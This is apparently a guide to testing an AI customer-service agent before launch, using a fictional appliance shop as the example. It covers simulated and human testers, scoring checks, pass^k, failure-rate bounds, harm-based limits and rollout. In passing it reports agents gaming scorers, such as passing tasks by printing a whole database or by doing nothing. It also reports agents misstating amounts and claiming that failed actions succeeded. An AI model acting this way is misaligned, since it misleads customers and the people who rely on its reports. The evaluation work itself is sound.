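Simulated customers are better for finding faults than for showing that none remain. If a simulated customer follows her script and the agent refunds someone else with the same name, the agent has a fault, even if the customer was unrealistically polite. If the agent refunds the right person, the shop knows only that the agent can serve customers who explain themselves as clearly as the simulated one did.

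After each important change, the shop could run all 200 cases several times, using two different models to simulate the customers. People could then try 40 of the cases in one round of about six hours. Those 40 should include cases that the agent always passes in simulation, because otherwise the shop won't discover where the simulated customers were too easy.

The testers should come from outside the company and include speakers of the dialects that the shop's customers use. They should be given a goal and the necessary facts, but choose their own wording. If the agent fails with human testers on a case that it passes in simulation, an employee can read both conversations, find what the people did differently and add it to the simulated customer's script. The shop then needs conversations with other people to check the revised simulator. It should use the results from human testers to estimate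 the agent's success with real customers.

### Scoring by records, statements and a judging model

A program can compare the final records with the correct ones, as in τ-bench. This catches a wrong refund even if the conversation was friendly. Zhu and colleagues add that the comparison must accept every correct final state and check records that should not change. For example, a program that checks only Nadia's order would miss a mistaken refund on another customer's order.

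Comparing records misses what the agent said and the steps it took. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 63 airline conversations in which an agent built on Mistral-Large-3 got full marks even though a judging model (a language model that assesses conversations) had flagged a violation. On review, 60 of the 63 flags were correct. In one conversation, the agent gave a total of $282 when its tools' output implied $542. In another, it offered a $100 certificate to an ineligible customer.

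An agent can also skip a check and still pass a test by luck. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a booking and got full marks, but never checked the booking again to confirm the cancellation. This did no harm in the test. In the shop, where a tool can fail without reporting an error, the agent might tell a customer that a return has been created when it hasn't.

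A program can check what the agent said by searching its messages for required text. This works well for amounts, part numbers and dates, if the program accepts both "17 May" and "May 17th". It works badly for meaning, because a search for "discontinued" would pass "The DW45 has not been discontinued" and fail "We no longer sell the DW45". The search can also pass an agent that says too much. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass 3.6% of τ-bench's retail tasks by printing the whole database.

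A judging model can recognise that "we no longer sell it" means "discontinued". It needs the policy and the log of tool calls as well as the conversation, or it may accept a confident promise that the catalogue contradicts. It should also answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent told Nadia to stop using the kettle, because general impressions are less reliable. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate conversations, it gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness and higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but it scored task completion slightly more strictly.

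Judging models also make obvious mistakes. In one of the three false alarms in *Beyond Task Completion*, the judge mistook an explicit refusal for an approval. The other 60 cases show that its alarms were usually right, but they don't show how many violations it missed. To measure both false alarms and missed violations, the shop can have an employee mark fifty conversations, including some the judge passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

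Customers' own verdicts are useful, but they measure only whether the conversation seemed successful to the customer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it had passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of τ-bench's verdicts may have been wrong. But people can't see the database, so a customer whom the agent had promised a DW45 for Thursday would report a success even if the database didn't match the promise.

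The safest rule is to count a run as passed only if it passes every check, as CRM-Agent-Bench and Thinkingbox's benchmark do. Thinkingbox's benchmark checks the final records in all 507 of its tasks, and also the agent's last reply in 30 of them.

### The agent that does nothing

τ-bench shows how much unchanged records can inflate a score. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of its airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were impossible on purpose, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of them. Its 38% on the airline tasks was higher than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o.

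A score can hide this even when the agent tries to work. In *WorkBench* (2024), 122 of the 690 tasks require no action. One agent completed 77% of those but only 2% of the rest, so nearly all of its 16% overall score came from tasks that required no action. The shop should therefore report separate scores for cases that need a change and cases that don't.

The scoring can prevent the problem by requiring evidence that the agent did the work behind a refusal. In Nadia's first message, she asks to return a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. The table shows how two useless agents and a correct one would do on this part of the case.

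| Check | Silent agent | Agent that always hands over | Correct agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No return or refund in the records | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The log shows a lookup of Nadia's order | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The reply says that the return period ended on 17 May | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No handover | Pass | Fail | Pass |

If the tester had written only the records check, all three would have passed. A shop can find such gaps by running the silent agent and the one that always hands over through the whole suite before it tests the real agent. The silent agent should fail every case, and the one that always hands over should pass only the rare cases where a handover without any facts is good enough.

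Zhu and colleagues also suggest an automatic solver, a program that carries out the correct steps for each case. If the solver fails, the case or its scoring is broken. An easy case that every agent fails, or a hard one that every agent passes, also deserves a close look.

### Omissions and unsupported actions

Two versions of the agent might each fail 20 of 100 cases. In one version, 18 of the failures are omissions, such as a return the agent never started. In the other, 15 are unsupported actions, such as a refund to the wrong card. Many customers affected by an omission can write again, but the shop may never recover money lost to an unsupported action. But an omission can be just as serious if the missing step is Nadia's injury report, so the shop should record which step was missing and how often.

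One run can contain both kinds of error. If the agent returns the other Susan Clarke's toaster, it has failed to make the return the customer wanted and made one nobody asked for. The tester should record both errors.

Giving each failed run a single label can lose this information. Li and colleagues sorted Thinkingbox's failures by their main symptom. On average across 14 models, 10.3% of failures were wrong changes to the records, and 2.9% were cases where the agent had the information but made no change. Nearly 80% were classed as tool-use failures, which included agents that carried on as if a failed action had worked. Such an agent may also leave a required change undone, so the 2.9% figure probably underestimates omissions.

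Seshadri and colleagues counted the two kinds of error separately. With simulated customers, the agent left out a required action in 17.8% of conversations and took an unnecessary one in 5.6%. With people, it left out a required action in 15.8% to 25.3% of conversations, depending on the group, and took an unnecessary one in 7.6% to 13.3%. The agent therefore took unnecessary actions more often with every group of people than with simulated customers, which is another reason to have people try the cases that involve refunds.

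### Repeating each case

A single pass may be luck, so the shop should run each case several times and calculate pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged over the cases. When Sierra introduced this measure with τ-bench in 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks.

The value of pass^8 depends on how failures are spread across the cases. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on every case, pass^8 is 0.9⁸ = 43%. If half the cases always succeed and half succeed 80% of the time, the mean is still 90%, but pass^8 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 58%. The table adds a third possibility and compares pass^8 with pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight runs succeeds.

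| Chance of success | Mean success | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | 90% | 43% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% on half the cases, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% on nine cases in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If customers bring every case equally often, all three agents fail one customer in ten. The pass^8 score adds information about how predictable those failures are. An agent that always fails the same cases is easier to repair, and the shop can hand those requests to staff in the meantime.

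A tester who runs each case only once can mistake chance for improvement. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 100 cases, about ten will fail on the first run. When the tester rewrites an instruction and reruns those ten, about nine will pass even if the new instruction has no effect.

To estimate pass^k, the shop runs each case n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that case is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

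pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If three of four runs succeed, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. The shop averages these estimates over all its cases. Squaring the 75% success rate instead would give 56%, and on average this method overstates the agent's reliability. The section "How many cases to run and when to launch" covers confidence bounds for these figures.

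A simulated customer's messages also differ between runs, which causes some of the variation in results. If a case passes only sometimes, the tester can replay the customer's messages from one failed conversation several times. If the agent's first wrong step appears in only some of the replays, the agent itself is inconsistent.

Li and colleagues ran each of Thinkingbox's 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have completed only 0.03% of them all 20 times (0.665²⁰), so its successes were concentrated in tasks that it handled reliably. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

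The two measures differed widely for Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time, so its results were mixed on 78% of them. Success in at least one run is a reasonable measure when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer can with code. The appliance shop's customer gets only one attempt, and if the agent sends a refund to a stranger, a correct second try won't recover the money.

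Even the single-run results may overstate how well an agent would handle a shop's real customers. Thinkingbox's simulated customers cooperate and never change their goal, so its tasks don't include, for example, a customer who agrees to return a toaster and then asks to exchange it.

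## How many cases to run and when to launch

An agent that fails 5% of requests about discontinued products still has a 21% chance of passing 30 such test cases in a row. Before deciding whether to launch, the appliance shop needs to work out which failure rates its test results rule out and which rate it can accept for each type of request.

### What a clean result rules out

If the agent fails a share p of requests and the cases are independent, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

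(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After a run with no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate above which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is 9.5% for 30 cases, and it drops below 5% at 59 cases and below 1% at 299. For n cases it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs about 2,995 clean trials for a bound of 0.1%.

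A single failure in 59 cases raises the bound to about 7.8%, which is the value of p that solves (1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05. The shop would need 93 cases with only one failure to get back under 5%.

A good agent will sometimes fail a case, so a plan that allows no failures often rejects good agents. The table compares three plans that all keep the bound below 5%.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% failure rate passes |
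|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The shop should choose a plan before it runs the cases. If it has time for 124 cases, the larger test gives a good agent a better chance of passing. *CORE-RL* (2026) points out that the number of cases needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. For an agent that fails 4% of requests, a shop would need well over a thousand cases to show that the rate is below 5%.

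The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur notes that a clean result places no limit on failures in live traffic unless the tester has a reason to think live requests resemble the test cases. If an employee wrote thirty cases with the catalogue open and the agent passed them all, that is evidence only of how the agent handles the kinds of requests that employee expects from customers.

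Public reports of tests with no failures need the same care. In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about its services, all 508 attempts to trick the system failed, according to Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on their success rate would be 0.6%. But attackers adapt after each refusal, and Kaur counts an adaptive series of messages as one trial, however long it is, so the number of independent trials was probably well below 508.

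### Rewordings and repeated runs

Suppose a tester writes 12 return scenarios and words each one five ways. The agent passes all 60 cases, and the formula gives a bound of 4.9%. That bound is too low because rewordings of one scenario tend to fail together.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

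design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of wordings per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, every wording counts as a new case. If ρ is 1, all five wordings of a scenario always pass or fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 cases give about as much information as 60 / 3 = 20 independent cases.

Putting 20 into the formula gives a bound of 14%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies between scenarios. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of 10.6%, still more than twice the naive figure. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because it can't see whether failures cluster. The cautious solution is to count only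 the 12 scenarios, which gives a bound of 22% and doesn't require guessing the correlation.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but real test sets show the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined one with 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping made the uncertainty in the Anthropic models' scores 1.88 times as large. By Kish's formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. Miller's correction isn't reliable for 12 scenarios because it needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50, below which the calculated uncertainty tends to be too small.

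More wordings soon stop helping. With 12 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, two wordings each are worth 16 cases, three are worth 18, and even a hundred are worth fewer than 24. Two or three versions of an important scenario are therefore enough for this purpose, and the tester's time is better spent on new scenarios. (The wording pairs in "Dialects, accents and indirect wording" answer a different question, namely whether wording changes the result.)

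Repeated runs of one case aren't new cases either. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI method for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy, keeps all runs of a case together as one unit. Repeats still make the average more precise. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four runs per question then halve the variance of the score, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

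To set a lower bound on pass^8, the shop can run each case eight times and count it as passed only if all eight runs succeed. If the shop tests 59 independent cases and all of them pass, it can be 95% confident that pass^8 is at least 95%.

### False alarms across many request types

After an update, the shop might compare the old and new agents on 20 request types, using a 5% significance threshold for each. If the update changed nothing, the chance that at least one type appears to have changed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A team that reacts to every such result will waste a lot of time on false alarms.

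The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.25%. It makes false alarms rare but also makes real declines harder to detect. A shop that can easily write new cases may prefer to keep the 5% threshold and retest a type on fresh cases after an alarm. The chance of two false alarms in a row for one type is also 0.25%.

Testing several request types separately also makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance. If ten types all have failure rates exactly at their limits, and the shop uses a 95% bound for each and launches whichever ones pass, it has about a 40% chance of launching at least one. To be 95% confident about five types together, it can use a 99% bound for each. With a limit of 5%, that raises the number of clean cases needed per type from 59 to 90. The shop can keep the 95% bounds if it launches only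 when every type passes, because launching with a bad type then requires that type to pass, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

### Limits based on harm

Each request type needs its own limit on the failure rate, because a single limit would be too strict for a broken link and too lax for a dangerous heater. The shop can calculate most limits from the costs it estimated in "Choosing which unusual requests to test". Suppose it accepts an average loss of 25p per request from failures that nobody notices in time. A failed return costs £10 and has a 50% chance of going unnoticed, so the limit is 0.25 / (10 × 0.5) = 5%. For discontinued products, the limit is 0.25 / (20 × 0.6), or about 2%. For two customers who share a name, it is 0.25 / (120 × 0.8), or about 0.26%.

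A return request made in dialect has the same 5% failure limit as any other. The customer loses just as much when the request fails, and the small number of such customers is no reason to serve them worse.

The same calculation for the recalled heater gives 0.014%, but the shop should not average a fire against small losses. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by the consequences of their failures, states that a small expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. The shop therefore sets a different rule for the heater, under which any failure in testing blocks the launch.

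Kaur also bases the amount of evidence required on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the tester initially considers failure rates of 0.5% and 1% equally likely, it takes 915 trials without a failure to favour the lower rate strongly enough. That is about three times the 299 needed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

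### The shop's results

In this invented trial, most of the cases come from five months of tickets, and each describes a different situation. Only ten tickets were about the heater, so testers wrote 60 cases.

| Request type | Requests per month | Cases | Failures | 95% upper bound | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 9,500 | 400 | 8 | 3.6% | 5% | Pass |
| Discontinued product | 50 | 250 | 0 | 1.2% | 2% | Pass |
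| Return in dialect or indirect wording | 150 | 59 | 1 | 7.8% | 5% | Run more cases |
| Two customers with one name | 10 | 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 0.26% | Hand to staff |
| Recalled heater | 2 | 60 | 2 | 10.1% | No failures | Block the launch |

The agent passed 98.7% of all 819 cases. To estimate everyday performance, the shop again weights each type's success rate sₕ by its share of traffic wₕ:

overall success = Σ wₕsₕ

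This gives 98.0% for the five types together. The standard error is √(Σ wₕ²sₕ(1 − sₕ)/nₕ), or about 0.7 percentage points, and comes almost entirely from the ordinary requests. If the agent failed every heater question, the overall figure would fall by only 0.02 points, so the shop still needs the separate limits.

Ordinary requests and discontinued products pass. They would also pass with the stricter 99% bounds, which are 4.3% and 1.8%.

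The dialect result is inconclusive. The agent failed one of 59 cases, and another 34 clean cases would bring the upper bound on its failure rate below 5%. But this second chance makes the test easier to pass. An agent that really fails 5% of these requests would pass about 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A shop that expects to need an extension can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing such an agent on each attempt, which means requiring 72 clean cases at the start instead of 59.

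The agent made no mistakes with shared names, but the shop still hands these requests to staff. The shop would need about 1,150 cases without a mistake to meet the limit, and only ten such customers write each month. It is much cheaper to have an employee answer them.

The shop can't solve the heater problem this way. In both failures, the agent explained the timer because it missed the recall, so it would also have missed the need to hand over. The shop also can't keep heater owners out of the chat while serving everyone else. It would be better for the software to show the recall notice whenever a customer's message or order involves a recalled product, whatever the model writes. Testing alone could not show that the agent meets a limit of 0.014%, because that would take more than 21,000 clean cases. For failures this rare, Kaur advises admitting that clean results can't settle the question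 and relying on other evidence, such as a check of the code that shows the notice.

### Launch, narrow, extend or reject

The shop can launch the agent for everything it was designed to do, launch it for fewer request types, extend the trial, or reject it. The bounds on the failure rate help the shop choose between the last two. If the upper bound is above the limit but the observed rate is below it, as with dialect, the shop doesn't have enough evidence and can run more cases. If the lower bound is also above the limit, more cases are unlikely to help. For the heater, the 95% lower bound is about 0.6%, far above the 0.014% limit. Chatrath and colleagues likewise allow "insufficient evidence" as a result, and require a new test on unseen cases if the team changes anything in response.

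Rejecting the agent is reasonable if failures are spread over many request types, or if staff would have to take so many conversations that the agent saves no work. A survey reported in ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* suggests that many companies reject an agent only after launch: 74% of respondents had shut down or rolled back one that communicated with customers. Sinch, a vendor in this business, commissioned the survey, and the figure doesn't distinguish brief pauses from cancelled projects.

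Once the heater repair has passed its tests, the appliance shop would launch with a narrower remit. Its success then depends on the agent, the staff and the way the shop divides requests between them. Chatrath and colleagues express this as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of requests the agent keeps, a is its success rate on those, and h is the success rate of staff on the rest. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded with 97% of ordinary requests and 40% of off-path ones, or 94.2% overall. If it hands over exactly the 5% that are off-path and staff resolve 98% of them, the total rises to 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 97.1%. If it hands over a random 5%, the total is only 94.3%.

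Chatrath and colleagues measured this effect in an audit of patient records with 16 AI systems and 750 cases. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a human reviewer, but Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Cases were selected for review based on each system's stated confidence, so a system whose confidence better matched its accuracy needed fewer reviews. The calculation depends on an assumption about how well reviewers perform, and auditing records is quite different from serving customers.

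### Testing the edge of the remit

A narrower remit works only if the agent recognises requests outside it. The shop has to test this with requests both inside and outside the remit. If the agent recognises 90% of the shop's 500 monthly unusual requests, it handles 50 that it should have passed to staff. If it also hands over 5% of the 9,500 ordinary requests by mistake, staff receive 475 unnecessary conversations on top of the 450 they need to see.

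Where possible, the shop should use facts that software can check to decide when the agent hands over a request. A lookup that finds two Susan Clarkes can trigger a handover without any judgement by the model, and so can a refund above £200. Software can't so easily recognise an injury in a sentence about steam, or an indirect request to return a kettle, so these cases need more tests.

GOV.UK Chat shows how an agent can be too quick to treat a request as out of scope. In the website pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. The team then let it ask clarifying questions. The Government Digital Service reports that it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

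Companies often begin by giving the agent a narrow range of requests. EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026) reports that the telecoms company started with selected broadband faults, which make up a small share of its calls, and kept human advisers available. *MindFlow* (2025) describes a live trial in an online household-goods shop that covered only two very common types of question, those about products and those about orders and delivery. Starting with a narrow range limits the damage while a company learns, but the company has to test again each time it widens that range.

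The shop also needs enough staff for the handovers. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A shop under this rule can't use "hand to staff" as a decision when nobody is on duty at night.

### Drafts, small releases and rollback

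After the test cases, the appliance shop can let the agent write drafts that employees check. Langfuse's *Customer support chatbot*, an illustrative example from a vendor of monitoring software, places this phase between offline tests and contact with customers. In that example, the phase begins once the drafts are good enough for the support team to want them. Before the agent writes to customers directly, the shop should score each draft as it was before the employee's corrections and apply the same limits as in the test.

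A short run of approved drafts is weak evidence that the agent is reliable. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents' actions, calculates that ten clean approvals in a row are compatible with a failure rate of 25.9%.

Next, the shop can release the agent to a small share of customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a company that gives new versions to 1–5% of customers while tracking how many conversations end without staff, how satisfied customers are, how often the agent hands over and how many errors occur. These figures reveal common problems quickly, but a false promise that pleases the customer would improve the figures for satisfaction and conversations completed without staff.

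For that reason, some companies run simulated conversations before a live test. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), on agents for a service with 140 million customers, recommends this because a live test exposes customers to an unproven change. It reports that the share of requests resolved without staff was 4.9 percentage points higher for one agent developed this way than for an agent for a related task. According to ZenML's *One-Click Simulation and Evaluation Platform for Support Chatbots* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash used to try changes on 1% of live traffic and read the transcripts, which took hours to weeks and made rare cases hard to catch. DoorDash claims that simulation helped it cut invented answers by 90% and that the improvement carried over to live customers. The companies reported all these results themselves, and none shows how the agents handled a particular rare request.

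The British government's release is better documented. The first GOV.UK Chat pilot had 10,136 users on the web, and the second had 641 in an app. Experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. The team then released the assistant in the app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it. More than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, when Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported the same performance as in the pilot. A shop could also launch without an announcement, but it would need stricter limits because GOV.UK Chat only gives information and can't issue a refund.

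Before the first live conversation, the shop should decide which problems would make it roll back (return to the previous version or to staff). One refund to a stranger could justify switching off the refund tool, while a rise in unnecessary handovers might only justify not expanding the release further. If each tool has its own switch, the shop can disable refunds and keep the order lookup. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a live customer-service agent with such switches for its search and answer formats. The shop should test the rollback during the trial.

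### What calls for another test

A launch decision applies to one combination of model, instructions, policy, records and tools. When the shop changes any of these, some of the evidence no longer applies.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | The whole suite, the wording pairs and a round with human testers |
| New policy rule | The whole suite, after someone has updated the correct outcomes |
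| New or altered tool | The whole suite, including cases in which the tool fails |
| One appliance discontinued or recalled | Cases that name it, their control cases and a few new ones |

Even a change to one tool is a reason to run every case. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* explains from the company's own experience that parts which work separately can fail where they connect, so engineers have to test the full path. The company in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* runs its full suite before any change of model. AWS recommends that teams automatically block a release if results for failure handling drop, and that they review their cases every quarter. A rented model can also change when its developer withdraws a version, so the shop should ask for notice and set aside time to retest.

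A change can improve results overall and still make some of them worse. The GOV.UK Chat team judged each change by six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and relevance, and aimed to improve at least one without making another worse. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the team avoids fixes aimed at single questions, because an improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. For the shop's agent, a rule about all discontinued products is more useful than an instruction about the DW45 alone.

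### Hidden cases and live failures

Developers need some cases they can read, run and repair, but the shop also needs cases they haven't seen for the launch decision. Suppose the team tries ten versions of the agent on the same 59 cases, and each version's true failure rate on such requests is 5%. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passed all 59 would be 39%. Similar versions usually pass and fail together, so the true chance would be lower, but the best version's score would still make it look more reliable than it is. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses a related problem by testing all its candidate release rules together and limiting the chance of choosing one that allows too many errors. A simpler option is for the shop to choose a version using the visible cases and test only that version on the hidden ones.

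Someone outside the development team should keep the hidden cases and report only the number of failures for each request type. If the agent fails a case, the developers may need to read the conversation to fix the problem. Once they read it, the case moves to the visible set, and the keeper writes new hidden cases for the next decision. In a small shop, the keeper could be the employee who sets the returns policy.

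Live failures are the best source of new cases. DoorDash bases its simulated customers on real conversations. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a system that sends live conversations to reviewers and adds them to sets of cases for replay, but never uses them to change the agent's rules directly. Delaying rule changes is useful because a complaint may be mistaken, and a hasty new rule may make the agent worse at handling ordinary requests.

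Suppose a customer in January returns an air fryer that her brother gave her, and the agent emails him to confirm the refund. An employee corrects the mistake and removes the names from the conversation. A tester then recreates the order as it was that day, and the person responsible for the policy decides who should receive the money and the email. The tester writes several gift returns and a control case in which the buyer returns the item herself. Some of these cases go to the developers and others to the person who keeps the hidden cases. The tester leaves all of them out of the estimate of everyday success because they were added to the suite in response to a failure.
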